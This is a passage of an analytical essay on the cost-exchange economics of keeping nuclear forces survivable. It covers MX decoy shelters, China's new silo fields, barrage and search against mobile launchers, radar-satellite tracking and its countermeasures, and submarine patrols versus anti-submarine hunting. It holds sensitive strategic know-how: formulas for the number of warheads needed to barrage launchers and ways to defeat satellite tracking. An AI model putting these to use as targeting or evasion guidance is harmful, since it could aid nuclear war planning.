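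The saving depended on conditions that OTA thought hard to meet. The defence unit would have had to be indistinguishable from both the missile and the decoys, and to keep working near nuclear explosions more severe than any that such complex equipment had faced. The United States would also have had to amend or leave the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The Soviet Union could then have built its own defences, and the United States might have had to buy more warheads in response.

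### What secrecy required

An observer could have told a decoy from the missile if the decoy was lighter, cooler or less magnetic, or if the truck made different journeys or longer stops when it carried the real missile. OTA counted dozens of clues like these and called the effort to remove them "the equivalent of a new technology". One proposal was to fill each decoy with enough of the right metal, suitably arranged, to fool a metal detector.

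Making decoys as heavy as the real launchers was expensive. GAO reported that by October 1980 the loaded launcher and its decoy each weighed about 500,000 pounds. The plan needed 4,400 decoys, which would together weigh roughly a million tonnes. The truck had grown from 750,000 to 1.1 million pounds in five months, partly because it had to shield its load from view. The 204 trucks required would cost about $8 million each, or $1.6 billion in total. Engineers had still not decided how to eliminate the remaining differences between missile and decoy.

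The system also had to guard against spying. Planners looked only at sites at least 200 nautical miles from a foreign border, partly to make it harder to use sensors from abroad, and they considered 100 to 300 long-range radar stations to watch the deployment area. The public could still go anywhere outside the fenced 2.5-acre plots around the shelters, and the Air Force considered asking for a law against sensing devices. Neither OTA's estimate nor the Air Force's included compensation for disruption to local communities or the cost of restoring damaged rangeland, each of which could have reached several billion dollars.

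Arms control also required the United States to convince the Soviet Union that the 4,600 shelters held only 200 missiles, without showing which 200. The design included barriers between clusters and two ports in each shelter roof. At least once a year, crews would dig away five feet of earth and uncover the ports for Soviet satellites. These features cost about $1 billion. GAO thought some of them, especially the ports, were unnecessary because satellites could already watch each missile being assembled and delivered.

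A partial leak would also have mattered. If the Soviet Union could have ruled out 13 shelters in each cluster, it would have needed only ten warheads to attack each MX, which carried ten, and the United States would have lost its numerical advantage. Soviet planners would also have had to trust their intelligence, since a mistake would have left missiles intact. OTA expected some doubt about the secrecy to remain even after the system was built and tested.

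### Many warheads at one aim point

MIRVs make a missile in a known silo a better target. An attacker that fires two warheads at a silo holding a single-warhead missile uses two warheads for each one it can destroy. If the silo holds an MX with ten warheads, the attacker uses one for every five it can destroy.

Hiding the missile reverses part of this. An attacker must cover the same shelters whether the missile carries one warhead or ten, so a larger load lets more warheads survive per shelter built. Soule and Davison compared the MX with the existing Minuteman III, which carried three warheads. For 500 warheads to survive, a system of modified Minuteman IIIs would cost $19.6 billion and an MX system $30.9 billion. For 1,500 to survive, the Minuteman system would cost $109 billion and the MX system $37.8 billion. The Minuteman cost rose so steeply because the 550 missiles carried only 1,650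 warheads, nearly all of which would have to survive. The MX was therefore cheaper for a large surviving force if the missiles' locations stayed secret, but if the locations leaked, each MX destroyed would be a greater loss.

The Reagan administration abandoned the shelters in October 1981. The Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles into existing Minuteman silos, which left 500 warheads at 50 known aim points.

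### China's silo fields

In 2021 the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation that tracks nuclear forces, and other groups found three fields of missile silos under construction in the deserts of northern China. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, count 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin, with silos spaced about three kilometres apart. China is also adding 30 silos elsewhere for an older type of missile, for a total of 350 new silos, compared with the 18 it had before.

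Estimates of how many of China's new silos hold missiles depend heavily on the Pentagon. Its 2024 report on China's military said that at least some did. The 2025 report said that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the 320 silos in the three fields with DF-31-class missiles. Kristensen and colleagues saw no widespread loading in several companies' commercial satellite images, though they note that China could have done it unobserved. They can reproduce the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600 Chinese warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos. The Pentagon also estimates that China has 550 intercontinental launchers but only 400 missiles for them, which would leave at least 150 launchers without a missile.

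Empty silos would work as decoys if the United States did not know which ones were full. Suppose that 100 of the 320 hold single-warhead missiles and that the United States fires two warheads at each silo. It would use 640 warheads to attack 100, or 6.4 for each. If it knew which silos were full, it would need 200, or two for each. The Pentagon's count of full silos suggests that American intelligence can detect at least some loading, and it may also know which silos are full. Commercial satellites evidently cannot show this.

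China probably doesn't intend the silos to remain empty. American intelligence agencies expect it to put a missile in every one, according to a State Department statement reported by The War Zone, a defence news site, and repeated in Dnevnik.hr's *Zastrašujući razmjer kineskog nuklearnog arsenala*. Kristensen and colleagues read the shortage of missiles as a sign that China is still producing them. Repairs to the silos also suggest that China plans to use them, because an empty decoy's lid would only have to look right. American intelligence reported in early 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly. In spring 2024, satellites photographed covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, apparently for maintenance.

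Researchers differ on how the silos are meant to protect China's ability to retaliate. Zhang's *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026) draws on Chinese-language sources and argues that the main motive is fear that American counterforce and missile defences could defeat a small force. More aim points would address part of that fear. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), a paper from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argues that China is probably adopting an "early warning counterstrike" posture, in which it would launch its missiles before incoming warheads landed. In December 2024, China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, which fits that reading. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* quotes the Pentagon's view that the test showed China could launch silo-based missiles rapidly. The two explanations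 are compatible, because numerous silos would force the United States to launch a large attack, which China's warning system would be more likely to detect.

In peacetime the silos may matter less than the places where China stores its warheads. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* reported in November 2026 that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counts only about 34 Chinese warheads as deployed. A surprise attack on the storage sites would have far fewer aim points than one on 320 silos. Kristensen and colleagues think a surprise attack is unlikely and expect that rising tension would give China time to fit the warheads to its missiles.

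China has barely acknowledged the silo fields and has not published their cost. The American side of the ratio is easier to express in warheads. Assigning two warheads to each of the 320 silos would use about a third of the roughly 1,800 deployed US warheads, and that third would be unavailable for use against Russia. An empty silo would take up as many warheads as a full one. The ratio therefore favours China if it can build a silo for less than the United States spends to field two more warheads.

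The price of those two warheads has probably fallen since New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. The American military stockpile holds about 3,700 warheads, and the United States could return some of the undeployed ones to its existing missiles. Like the Soviet option of adding small warheads to existing missiles in response to the MX, this costs much less than buying new missiles but works only until the existing ones are full.

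## Mobile launchers: the cost of hiding and the cost of searching

A state that puts its missiles on trucks spends money on vehicles, crews and space to drive in, rather than on silos. A nuclear explosion can wreck a launcher a few kilometres away, so one warhead is usually enough if the attacker knows where the launcher is. Otherwise, the attacker must either barrage the area or search for each launcher and strike it before it moves away. A countermeasure that works well against one of these methods may not work against the other.

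### Decoys against searching, space against barrage

The number of warheads needed for a barrage is roughly

area in which the launchers may be / area that one warhead covers

An attacker who barrages the whole deployment area pays the same to destroy 10 launchers as 1,000, but doubling the area doubles the cost. An attacker who searches for launchers instead pays for each vehicle they must find, identify and hit, so every extra launcher or decoy adds to the cost. Extra area matters much less in a search if satellites already watch the whole country.

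In a hypothetical case, 100 launchers roam over 20,000 square kilometres. A warhead costs 1 unit of money and covers 20 square kilometres, so a full barrage costs 1,000 units. A search costs 300 units for sensors plus 4 warheads for each vehicle found, or 700 units if it finds all 100 launchers. The retaliating side can buy 100 convincing decoys for 100 units, and can double the area for another 100.

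| Retaliating side buys | Its cost | Barrage | Search | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |
| 100 decoys | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Double the area | 100 | 2,000 | 700 | 700 |
| Both | 200 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

The decoys add 400 units to the cost of searching, but the disarming side can switch to a barrage and pay only 300 more than before. Another 100 decoys would not raise its costs further, because it need not pay more than the price of a barrage. Extra area does not help by itself if the disarming side can search, but it makes a barrage more expensive, so further decoys become worth buying. The retaliating side therefore has to keep both methods expensive.

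### The Small ICBM

American planners worked out the cost of a barrage in the 1980s, when the United States was developing an intercontinental missile small enough to carry on a truck. The Small ICBM, or Midgetman, would have weighed at most 37,000 pounds, compared with about 100 tons for the MX, and carried one or two warheads. Its launch vehicle was meant to withstand a blast pressure of about 30 pounds per square inch. Protecting the electronics against much higher pressures was very expensive.

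*Forgoing SALT* (Dombey 1986), a CBO working paper, assumed 500 single-warhead missiles at four bases in the south-western United States. In its scenario, the Soviet Union attacks without warning, and the launchers have just under 30 minutes to scatter. Soviet planners reserve 3,000 of their best warheads for silos and command posts, hold back their submarine missiles and some land-based ones, and use the rest of their large land-based missiles for the barrage.

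If N launchers spread evenly over an area A, and the barrage covers an area B, the expected number of survivors is

N × (1 − B/A)

Dombey's results fit this formula if the launchers could spread over about 22,000 square miles.

| Soviet force in 1996 | Area barraged (square miles) | Survivors out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Within SALT-type limits | 12,305 | about 220 |
| Expanded to 21,000 warheads | 19,159 | fewer than 65 |
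| Expanded, with launchers spread over twice the area | 19,159 | about 282 |

The expanded force used about 8,500 warheads in the barrage, or 40 per cent of all Soviet warheads, to destroy 435 American ones. That is nearly 20 for each warhead destroyed, and each Soviet warhead covered about 2.25 square miles. At the same coverage, the number needed rises in proportion to the area:

| Dispersal area (square miles) | Warheads to destroy 50% of launchers | Warheads to destroy 90% |
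|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 2,400 | 4,400 |
| 22,000 | 4,900 | 8,800 |
| 44,000 | 9,800 | 17,600 |

Dombey then compared three ways of keeping at least 250 American warheads alive against the expanded Soviet force. The planned system would have cost about $45 billion over its life. For another $73 billion, the United States could have bought 1,436 more missiles. For another $30 billion, it could have put two warheads on half of the original missiles and bought 593 more two-warhead missiles. For another $2 billion, it could have moved half of the 500 launchers to three existing Minuteman bases in the north, which would have roughly doubled the dispersal area.

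The formula also gives the number of extra warheads the Soviet Union would have needed to cut the survivors back to 65. The same paper priced 867 MX missiles for existing silos at $27 billion, or about $3.1 million per warhead. That per-warhead figure can stand in for the unknown Soviet price.

| American measure | Cost (1987 dollars) | Extra Soviet warheads to cancel it | Marginal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
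| 1,436 more missiles | $73 billion | 930 | 0.04 |
| Two-warhead missiles | $30 billion | 930 | 0.1 |
| Twice the area | $2 billion | 8,500 | 13 |

Extra missiles raise the attacker's costs here because the barrage leaves 13 per cent of the area uncovered, and some of the added missiles would be there. If the barrage covered the whole area, the ratio for extra missiles would be zero. The ratio for extra area would exceed 4 even if a Soviet warhead cost only $1 million.

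The $2 billion was low because the northern bases already existed and the missiles were in the programme anyway. A country without spare bases or empty land would pay more. Dombey also counted land that the launchers could not enter, which Soviet planners could have left out of the attack. The attack would have been an odd use of warheads, since it would have used 40 per cent of the Soviet arsenal to attack about 3 per cent of the American one. Soviet submarine missiles could have arrived sooner, before the launchers had gone far, but using them would have given the United States time to launch its silo missiles before the Soviet land-based ones arrived.

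The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Case for Mobile ICBMs* (1988), by an advocate of the programme, reports a separate estimate from the staff of Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee. Destroying 90 per cent of 500 Small ICBMs would take 112 of the Soviet Union's 308 SS-18 missiles if the launchers were spread over 4,000 square miles, their likely peacetime area, but 787 if they had warning and spread over 28,000. The number of missiles required rose sevenfold with the area, as the formula predicts, and most of the protection came from receiving the warning and acting on it.

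The missile's own cost limited the programme. The same article called 1,000 Small ICBMs too expensive and recommended 500, along with 50 ten-warhead MX missiles on trains, which cost less per warhead. The United States cancelled the Small ICBM in 1992 and has no mobile intercontinental missiles, but Russia and China do.

### The age of a sighting

Searching shrinks the area that an attacker must barrage. Li Bin of Tsinghua University calculated by how much in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007). Li assumed that China had 20 DF-31 launchers and that the United States knew where each one was when it launched its attack. An American submarine missile needs about 14 minutes to fly 4,000 kilometres. In that time, a launcher moving at v kilometres an hour can travel about 0.23v kilometres by road.

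A 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher within 2.875 kilometres, so it clears 5.75 kilometres of road. China had on average 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre of land. The number of warheads needed for each launcher is then

0.17 × π × (0.23v)² / 5.75 = 0.0049v²

| Launcher's speed | Warheads, average road density | Warheads, very dense roads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 |
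| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 |

Li considered 90 kilometres an hour technically difficult for a missile launcher, and the legal limit on the poorest standard roads was 20 kilometres an hour on uneven terrain and 40 on flat terrain. If the launchers moved at 40 kilometres an hour, 160 to 320 warheads could destroy all 20 of them. The United States then had 1,632 warheads of this type on its submarines. Li concluded that mobility alone could not protect a force of this size if the United States could find it.

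The number of warheads needed grows with the square of the time a launcher is out of view, as it does with the launcher's speed. If the last sighting was 10 minutes old when the missile was fired, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour has been out of view for 24 minutes by the time the warhead arrives, and the attacker needs about 24 warheads instead of 8. If the sighting was 30 minutes old, the attacker needs 80. For 20 launchers that is 1,600 warheads, or nearly all of the 100-kiloton warheads that Li counted on American submarines, though the attacker would need fewer if the launchers stayed close together. The attacker therefore gains a great deal from a shorter revisit time, the interval between one look and the next. According to pimpale's online essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, radar satellites now pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes.

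False alarms also raise the cost of an attack because they use up warheads. Suppose a country has 100 launchers on the road among 100,000 heavy trucks, and a sensor detects 95 per cent of the launchers but mistakes 1 per cent of the trucks for launchers. The sensor gives 95 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. At 8 warheads per alarm, the attacker needs about 8,800 warheads, compared with 760 if there were no false alarms, and it still misses five launchers. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent reduces the total to about 1,560. The attacker can avoid false alarms by following a launcher continuously from its garrison, but it must then keep track of the launcher in traffic.

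### What radar satellites can see

Satellite cameras can't photograph the ground through cloud, and ordinary ones don't work in the dark. Radar works in both conditions. A radar satellite can build a detailed still image from echoes collected along its path, which works best for objects that aren't moving. It can also detect moving vehicles by the small change in frequency they cause in the echo. This moving-target mode shows vehicles against a blank background, but it loses them when they stop or drive at right angles to the radar's line of sight.

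The American plans that Li examined began with Discoverer II, a proposal for 24 satellites at about $100 million each. Its sponsors expected the system to cost less than $10 billion over 20 years. Congress ended the program in 2000 because it doubted the cost and schedule estimates. Li modelled a later version with 21 satellites, each watching a given place for about 13 minutes before the next took over.

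Roadside obstacles would open gaps in this coverage. With three-storey buildings 3 metres from the launcher, the satellite could see it only from steep angles, and the chance of detection at any moment would be about 24 per cent. The chance would be similar beside steep hillsides and almost zero on a road with trees on both sides. Even on open ground, a launcher crossing the radar's line of sight could disappear for 36 to 100 seconds and move 200 to 560 metres. If it turned at a busy junction during that time, it might be unclear which of several vehicles to follow.

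A flat-sided metal cover would have made a launcher much harder for the satellites to detect. Its sides would reflect the radar beam away from the satellite, reducing the launcher's radar cross-section, which is its apparent size to radar in square metres. Li assumed a cross-section of 10 square metres for an uncovered launcher and calculated how many satellites would be needed to keep the same coverage as the cross-section shrank.

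| Launcher's radar cross-section (m²) | Satellites needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 110 |
| 0.2 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 2,139 |

The last row is a theoretical limit, and the front of the truck would be hard to shield. But even a cover that cut the radar cross-section only to 2 square metres would force the United States to buy 29 more satellites, which would cost $2.9 billion at the Discoverer II price. Spread over 20 launchers, that gives a break-even price of $145 million per cover. If the satellites cost a tenth as much, the break-even price would still be $14.5 million, which is high for a metal cover. The ratio almost certainly favours the retaliating side, although a larger force would need more covers against the same satellites. With 400 launchers and the cheaper satellites, the break-even price falls to about $700,000.

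Estimates of the satellites' cost vary widely. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald simulated satellite constellations and American attacks on large and small nuclear forces. He found that tracking launchers would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, at least 20 times the Discoverer II estimate, and that cheap countermeasures, some already in use, could defeat the system. Li reached a similar conclusion with satellites at $100 million each, so MacDonald's conclusion does not depend only on a high price.

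Radar satellites have become easier to buy since then. The Space Review reported that Germany signed a €1.7 billion contract for its own radar network in December 2025 and that several other European countries have made similar deals. These networks take pictures, which is much easier than tracking a particular truck continuously. But pimpale argues that a constellation able to track trucks continuously across a whole country is feasible with existing technology and notes that the United States plans the first launches of such a system for 2028. If that is right, the cost of the satellites will protect mobile missiles less than it did when Li and MacDonald made their estimates.

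### The price of staying hidden

The retaliating side's cheapest response to occasional satellite passes is to drive its launchers between shelters when no satellite is overhead. This stops working when coverage becomes continuous. The disarming side can also launch decoy satellites, which look like radar satellites from the ground and force the launchers to take cover more often.

Jamming can hide the satellite's echoes in noise or, with detailed knowledge of the receiver, create false ones. A jammer reveals its position, so a state would need to run jammers in places where it has no launchers. Decoy launchers don't have this problem, but they need drivers and guards, and they must behave like real launchers to be convincing.

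Covered roads give more protection. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves, and a layer of cloth on top blocks cameras. pimpale estimates that a state could build these covers within months, probably over a few hundred miles of remote government road, because the mesh would also block mobile phone and satellite navigation signals. If the satellites cost $300 billion, 300 miles of covered road would have to cost $1 billion a mile to match that.

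A short covered network would be easy to barrage, however. At Li's figure of 5.75 kilometres of road per warhead, barraging 300 miles would take only about 84 warheads, while barraging the 1.68 million kilometres of standard road in China would take about 290,000. A state that hides its launchers from radar by keeping them on a few covered roads gives up most of the space that protected them from a barrage. To regain that protection, it must build far more covered road or add blast-resistant shelters along the route. pimpale compares the result to the MX shelters, which were also fixed and expensive.

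Better sensors could raise the costs further. A satellite with a laser tuned to exhaust gases might detect a diesel engine through the mesh, though nobody has shown that it could pick out a single truck from orbit. The retaliating side could respond with sealed, ventilated tunnels or electric launchers, all of which cost much more than mesh. Running a second truck's engine in the same tunnel might be a less expensive way to confuse the laser.

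The other major cost is keeping the launchers away from their garrisons. Russia and China usually leave them there in peacetime, where an attacker could strike them without a barrage or a search. Constant patrols would use more fuel, crews and vehicles, and would put nuclear warheads on public roads. Li proposed a cheaper alternative for China: occasionally moving a few missiles to new hiding places, in cloudy weather and without warheads, and bringing the warheads in small vehicles if they were needed. This would work only if the United States lost track of the missiles during at least some of the moves and a crisis unfolded slowly enough to deliver the warheads. According to Chinese press accounts that Li cites, crews in one exercise fitted warheads on the fifth day after a simulated attack and launched on the eighth.

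Mobility can also reduce a missile's payload. Li estimated that a loaded DF-31 launcher weighed 55.7 tonnes, just under the 56.1-tonne limit for Chinese roads, and suspected that designers had accepted a smaller warhead and a shorter range to stay within the limit. A state that does this needs more missiles for the same retaliation, or has to plan on hitting fewer targets.

Rodriguez (2019), in *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?*, judged that reliably finding mobile targets was still an unsolved problem. The public evidence supports that judgment for dispersed launchers, but it is incomplete. American intelligence agencies keep their record of tracking mobile missiles secret, and public models can't include undisclosed methods.

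### Hunting launchers in wartime

The 1991 Gulf War was the best-known test of finding and striking mobile launchers. Iraq used them to fire nearly 90 modified Scud missiles at Israel and the Gulf states. The American-led coalition flew roughly 1,500 strikes against targets connected with Iraq's missiles, but only a minority were aimed at the mobile launchers. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers. A postwar survey commissioned by the US Air Force found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed even one, because the crews may have hit decoys, fuel trucks or other similar-looking vehicles. Patrolling aircrews saw missiles being launched on 42 occasions, but found a target and released weapons on only eight.

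The hunt may still have reduced the number of launches by making Iraqi crews hide for longer. This effect would matter little against a nuclear force, which may need to launch only once.

Israel had much more success against Iran in June 2025. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in twelve days, but its salvos shrank from over a hundred missiles on the first night to a few dozen a day or fewer in the second week. Israel said it had put roughly half or more of Iran's launchers out of action. Independent observers could not confirm the count, and Iran may also have been saving missiles. Israeli drones and aircraft could stay over western Iran with little opposition, as coalition aircraft could over Iraq, but Israel had far better sensors and years of intelligence on the missile bases.

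Neither campaign is directly comparable to a nuclear disarming strike. Iraqi and Iranian crews had to fire repeatedly, and each launch revealed the launcher's position and meant it had to return to a site where it could reload. Their attackers had days or weeks to learn from mistakes. In a disarming strike, the attacker would have to find nearly every launcher before any had fired, while the country's air defences were still working. Destroying half of the launchers in twelve days was useful to Israel, but the same result against a nuclear force would leave the other half free to retaliate on the first day.

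A conventional bomb has to land within metres of a launcher, while a 100-kiloton warhead can miss by more than two kilometres and still destroy it. A sighting too old or too vague for an Israeli pilot could therefore be good enough for a nuclear strike. Hitting a launcher once someone has seen it would be easier than the Scud hunt suggests, but telling launchers from trucks would be just as hard.

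## Missile submarines: the cost of patrols and the cost of tracking them

A missile submarine has far more room to hide than a truck. The oceans cover about 361 million square kilometres, and seawater stops radar within centimetres. But a submarine costs thousands of times as much as a truck. The retaliating side has to pay for the hulls, crews and repairs of its whole fleet, and only the boats at sea are hidden.

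### The price of a boat at sea

The US Navy has estimated that its 12 new Columbia-class submarines will cost about $126 billion, or $10.5 billion each. Britain estimates that its four Dreadnought-class submarines will cost £31 billion, or roughly $10 billion each, and holds another £10 billion in reserve for overruns. Both totals include expected inflation. Britain pays about as much per submarine as the United States, but far more for each one on patrol.

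Britain keeps one of its four missile submarines at sea at all times, while the others are in overhaul, training or preparing to leave. It must therefore buy the whole fleet, for about $41 billion, to keep one submarine hidden. An American Ohio-class boat has two alternating crews and spends an average of 77 days at sea and then 35 in port, so a boat in service is at sea 69 per cent of the time. If two of the 14 boats are in long overhauls, about eight are at sea, which agrees with the eight or nine that Pimpale gives as normal. The Columbia's reactor will not need refuelling, so the Navy expects 12 Columbia-class boats to replace the 14 Ohios. If ten of them are in service, about seven will be at sea, at a cost of $18 billion for each of those seven.

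| Fleet | Boats | Usually at sea | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 8 or 9 | about 60% |
| Britain | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| France | 4 | 1, sometimes more | 25% or more |
| China | 6 | probably about 1 | about 17% |

Keeping more missile submarines on patrol increases the number that would survive a strike without building more. The team behind a September 1964 study for the Director of Defense Research and Engineering assumed that 60 per cent of American missile submarines would normally be on station, and 80 per cent if the United States had warning of a war. In a fleet of 41, that is a difference of about eight submarines. Keeping eight more on station at the normal rate would have taken about 14 extra submarines. The team priced 26 extra submarines at $5.3 billion, so 14 would have cost about $2.8 billion.

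The team expected only 25 per cent of Soviet boats to be on station. At the American rate of 60 per cent, a Soviet fleet of 50 would have had 30 boats on station, five more than a fleet of 100 at the expected Soviet rate.

Adding a second crew is often the cheapest way to raise the patrol rate. If an American crew has about 155 people and each costs $150,000 a year, a second crew costs about $23 million a year, or $0.9 billion over 40 years. That is less than a tenth of the price of a submarine. More patrols also cause more wear and require more maintenance, which many navies struggle to provide. In recent years several British patrols have lasted more than six months, partly because other boats were not ready to take over.

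### Trailing and wide-area sensing

The disarming side can hunt submarines by trailing, which means following each one closely enough to sink it on command. It can also build sensors that locate submarines over a large area, and send aircraft, ships or missiles to destroy them. The cost of hunting n boats at sea is roughly

F + c × n

where F is the fixed cost and c is the cost of each additional boat. Trailing has a small F and a large c, because each submarine at sea needs at least one hunter. Wide-area sensing has a very large F and a small c.

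An American attack submarine costs about $5 billion, and a navy needs about three to keep one deployed, so trailing one more missile submarine costs about $15 billion. The cost-exchange ratio depends on how the retaliating side put that submarine on patrol. The last row of this table assumes a second crew raises a boat's time at sea from 30 to 60 per cent, so adding one boat on patrol takes three or four extra crews.

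| How the retaliating side adds one boat at sea | Its cost | Cost of trailing it | Marginal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hulls at the expected American patrol rate | $18 billion | $15 billion | 0.8 |
| New hulls at the British patrol rate | $41 billion | $15 billion | 0.4 |
| Second crews for existing boats | $3 billion | $15 billion | 5 |

The rows for new hulls exclude both sides' running costs. The United States already has about 50 attack submarines, so it could trail a few more boats by reassigning some from other work. It would run out quickly, though, because four more Chinese boats at sea would occupy about 12 attack submarines, or a quarter of the fleet.

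Building more submarines is a poor response to wide-area sensing. If a network can find every submarine in an ocean, each additional one costs the attacker only the weapons needed to sink it. The retaliating side does better to make the sensors less effective. It can make its submarines quieter, give them longer-range missiles so that they can patrol in more places, or keep them in home waters that its navy can defend. It can also release decoys that imitate a submarine's sound, or fill the water with noise.

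Suppose a sensor network costs $100 billion, and the retaliating side quiets its submarines enough to halve the distance at which each sensor can detect them. Each sensor then covers a quarter of the area, so the disarming side needs four times as many and must spend another $300 billion. If the quieting cost $30 billion, the cost-exchange ratio is 10 to 1 in the retaliating side's favor.

### The 1964 curves

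The September 1964 team plotted how much Soviet submarine payload would survive as the United States spent more on anti-submarine warfare. It considered fleets of 50 and 100 Soviet boats, each with 12 missiles with a range of 1,500 nautical miles. American surface ships would trail the boats on station, fire at missiles as they emerged and sink the submarine that had launched them. Aircraft would hunt boats travelling to their stations, and attack submarines would wait outside Soviet ports. American missiles would destroy about 20 per cent of the fleet in or near port.

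About $14 billion was enough to negate most of the Soviet submarine threat, and the team called this budget "somewhat independent of Soviet force size".

| Soviet fleet | Soviet cost | American cost of hunting it | Total ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 boats | $8.8 billion | $14 billion | 1.6 |
| 100 boats | $16.4 billion | $14 billion | 0.85 |

The second 50 boats cost the Soviet Union $7.6 billion but added little to American tracking costs, so the marginal ratio of American to Soviet spending was close to zero. That would be expected if the United States spent most of its tracking money on sensors and aircraft shared across boats, although surface ships also trailed individual boats.

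The United States could make a large early gain in anti-submarine warfare for about $2 billion by working its existing forces harder. Further progress required buying more underwater listening equipment, with little return at first. In the team's cheapest plans, spending on anti-submarine warfare stayed at about $2 billion until the goal reached 75 per cent of the population surviving, then jumped to about $15 billion. If the United States spent $15 billion and the hunt failed, about 15 per cent more of the population would die, or some 31 million people.

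Soviet improvements to the boats would have been much more effective than extra boats. The team estimated how many times the American cost would rise:

| Soviet boats destroyed | Missile range of 2,000 nautical miles | Quieter boats | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 2.0 | 2.75 |
| 60% | 1.25 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

Censors deleted the noise levels from the declassified copy, but the range in the middle column is still 1,500 miles, so the change was almost certainly in quieting.

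If the $14 billion bought roughly 80 per cent destruction, quieting the Soviet boats would have raised the American cost to $56 billion. The extra $42 billion is $420 million for each of 100 boats, which cost $164 million apiece. The Soviet Union could therefore have spent more than twice the price of each boat on quieting it and still added more to American costs than to its own. The longer missile range would have raised the American cost by $3.5 billion, or about $2.9 million for each of the 1,200 missiles.

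The Soviet Union could have lost this advantage by putting more payload on each boat. The team calculated that a quiet boat cost four times as much to hunt as a noisy one, so a quiet boat carrying about 70 kilopounds of payload was as worthwhile to hunt as a noisy one carrying 18. Britain and France face a similar problem today, because each may have its whole surviving force on a single submarine.

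The team called the multipliers "ballpark" figures. The performance estimates came from the Navy, and the team did not review them critically. Like the study's other American costs, the $14 billion left out most past spending. All of this probably made hunting submarines look cheaper than it would have been.

### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) argues that the United States hunted Soviet missile submarines more successfully than most analysts believed. Early Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so boats from the Soviet Union's western ports had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain into the Atlantic to threaten the United States.

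The United States laid a network of hydrophones, or underwater microphones, on the seabed, called the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS). Sound can travel hundreds of miles through the ocean because it bends back towards the depth where it travels slowest, which traps it in a channel. SOSUS gave only a submarine's rough position, so aircraft and attack submarines searched the area. An attack submarine could then follow a Soviet boat, sometimes for its whole patrol. If it lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the boat again.

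In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced the Delta class, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. The first of these missiles had a range of about 7,800 kilometres, compared with the 2,000 nautical miles (3,700 kilometres) that the 1964 team had considered. The boats no longer had to pass the American barrier, and Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them. The water there was also too shallow for the deep sound channel. But the Soviet Union had to commit much of its navy to guarding its missile submarines.

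The United States responded with ships that towed long lines of hydrophones and with temporary listening fields it could lay near Soviet waters. Its attack submarines could also try to detect a Delta as it left port. American submarines reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, and these taps would have revealed patrol schedules and tactics.

The evidence of trailing is strongest for the earlier period. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet boats they were trailing. For the 1980s, Long and Green rely more on recollection and inference. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the Navy knew exactly where Soviet missile submarines were and had attack submarines trailing those at sea. He was speaking about his own command, and no war tested the claim. Most records of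 intercepted communications are still classified, so the contribution of the cable taps has to be inferred. The Soviet Union, informed by spies inside the US Navy, behaved as though the threat was serious.

A navy that knows where submarines are may still be unable to sink all of them before any can fire. Long and Green take no position on whether an American strike would have worked. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1983 that neither side could covertly trail a whole fleet for long, and that countermeasures would deter both from building a fleet of trailing submarines. The evidence from the 1980s does not refute him, because it does not show how long the United States could have trailed every boat in a crisis.

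The United States may have lost much of this ability since then. pimpale quotes a retired senior naval intelligence officer who said in 2018 that the Navy could not be highly certain of finding Chinese missile submarines once a crisis began. Those submarines are probably noisier than Russia's. The current capability is secret, and one officer's remark is weak evidence about it.

### Is the ocean becoming transparent?

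Some analysts expect new sensors to make the ocean "transparent", so that submarines can no longer hide. As with mobile launchers, the sightings would also have to be recent. According to pimpale, a one-megaton depth charge can destroy a modern missile submarine within 2.25 miles, or 3.6 kilometres. If the boat moves at 10 kilometres an hour and the last sighting is t hours old, the number of these weapons needed to cover the area where it could be is roughly

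(10t / 3.6)² = 7.7t²

That is two weapons after half an hour, eight after an hour, about 280 after six hours and 4,400 after a day. No American missile carries a warhead that large, so the United States would need more weapons. A network that reports once a day could still guide aircraft or attack submarines to the right area, but it couldn't guide a missile strike by itself.

Passive sonar, which only listens, has become less useful as submarines have become quieter. Each 10-decibel reduction in noise cuts the sound power to a tenth. This cuts the detection range to about a third if sound spreads in all directions, or to a tenth if it stays trapped in a channel. A seabed array that could hear a 1960s submarine at 1,000 kilometres would hear one 20 decibels quieter at only 10 to 100 kilometres. Covering the same area would then take 100 to 10,000 times as many sensors.

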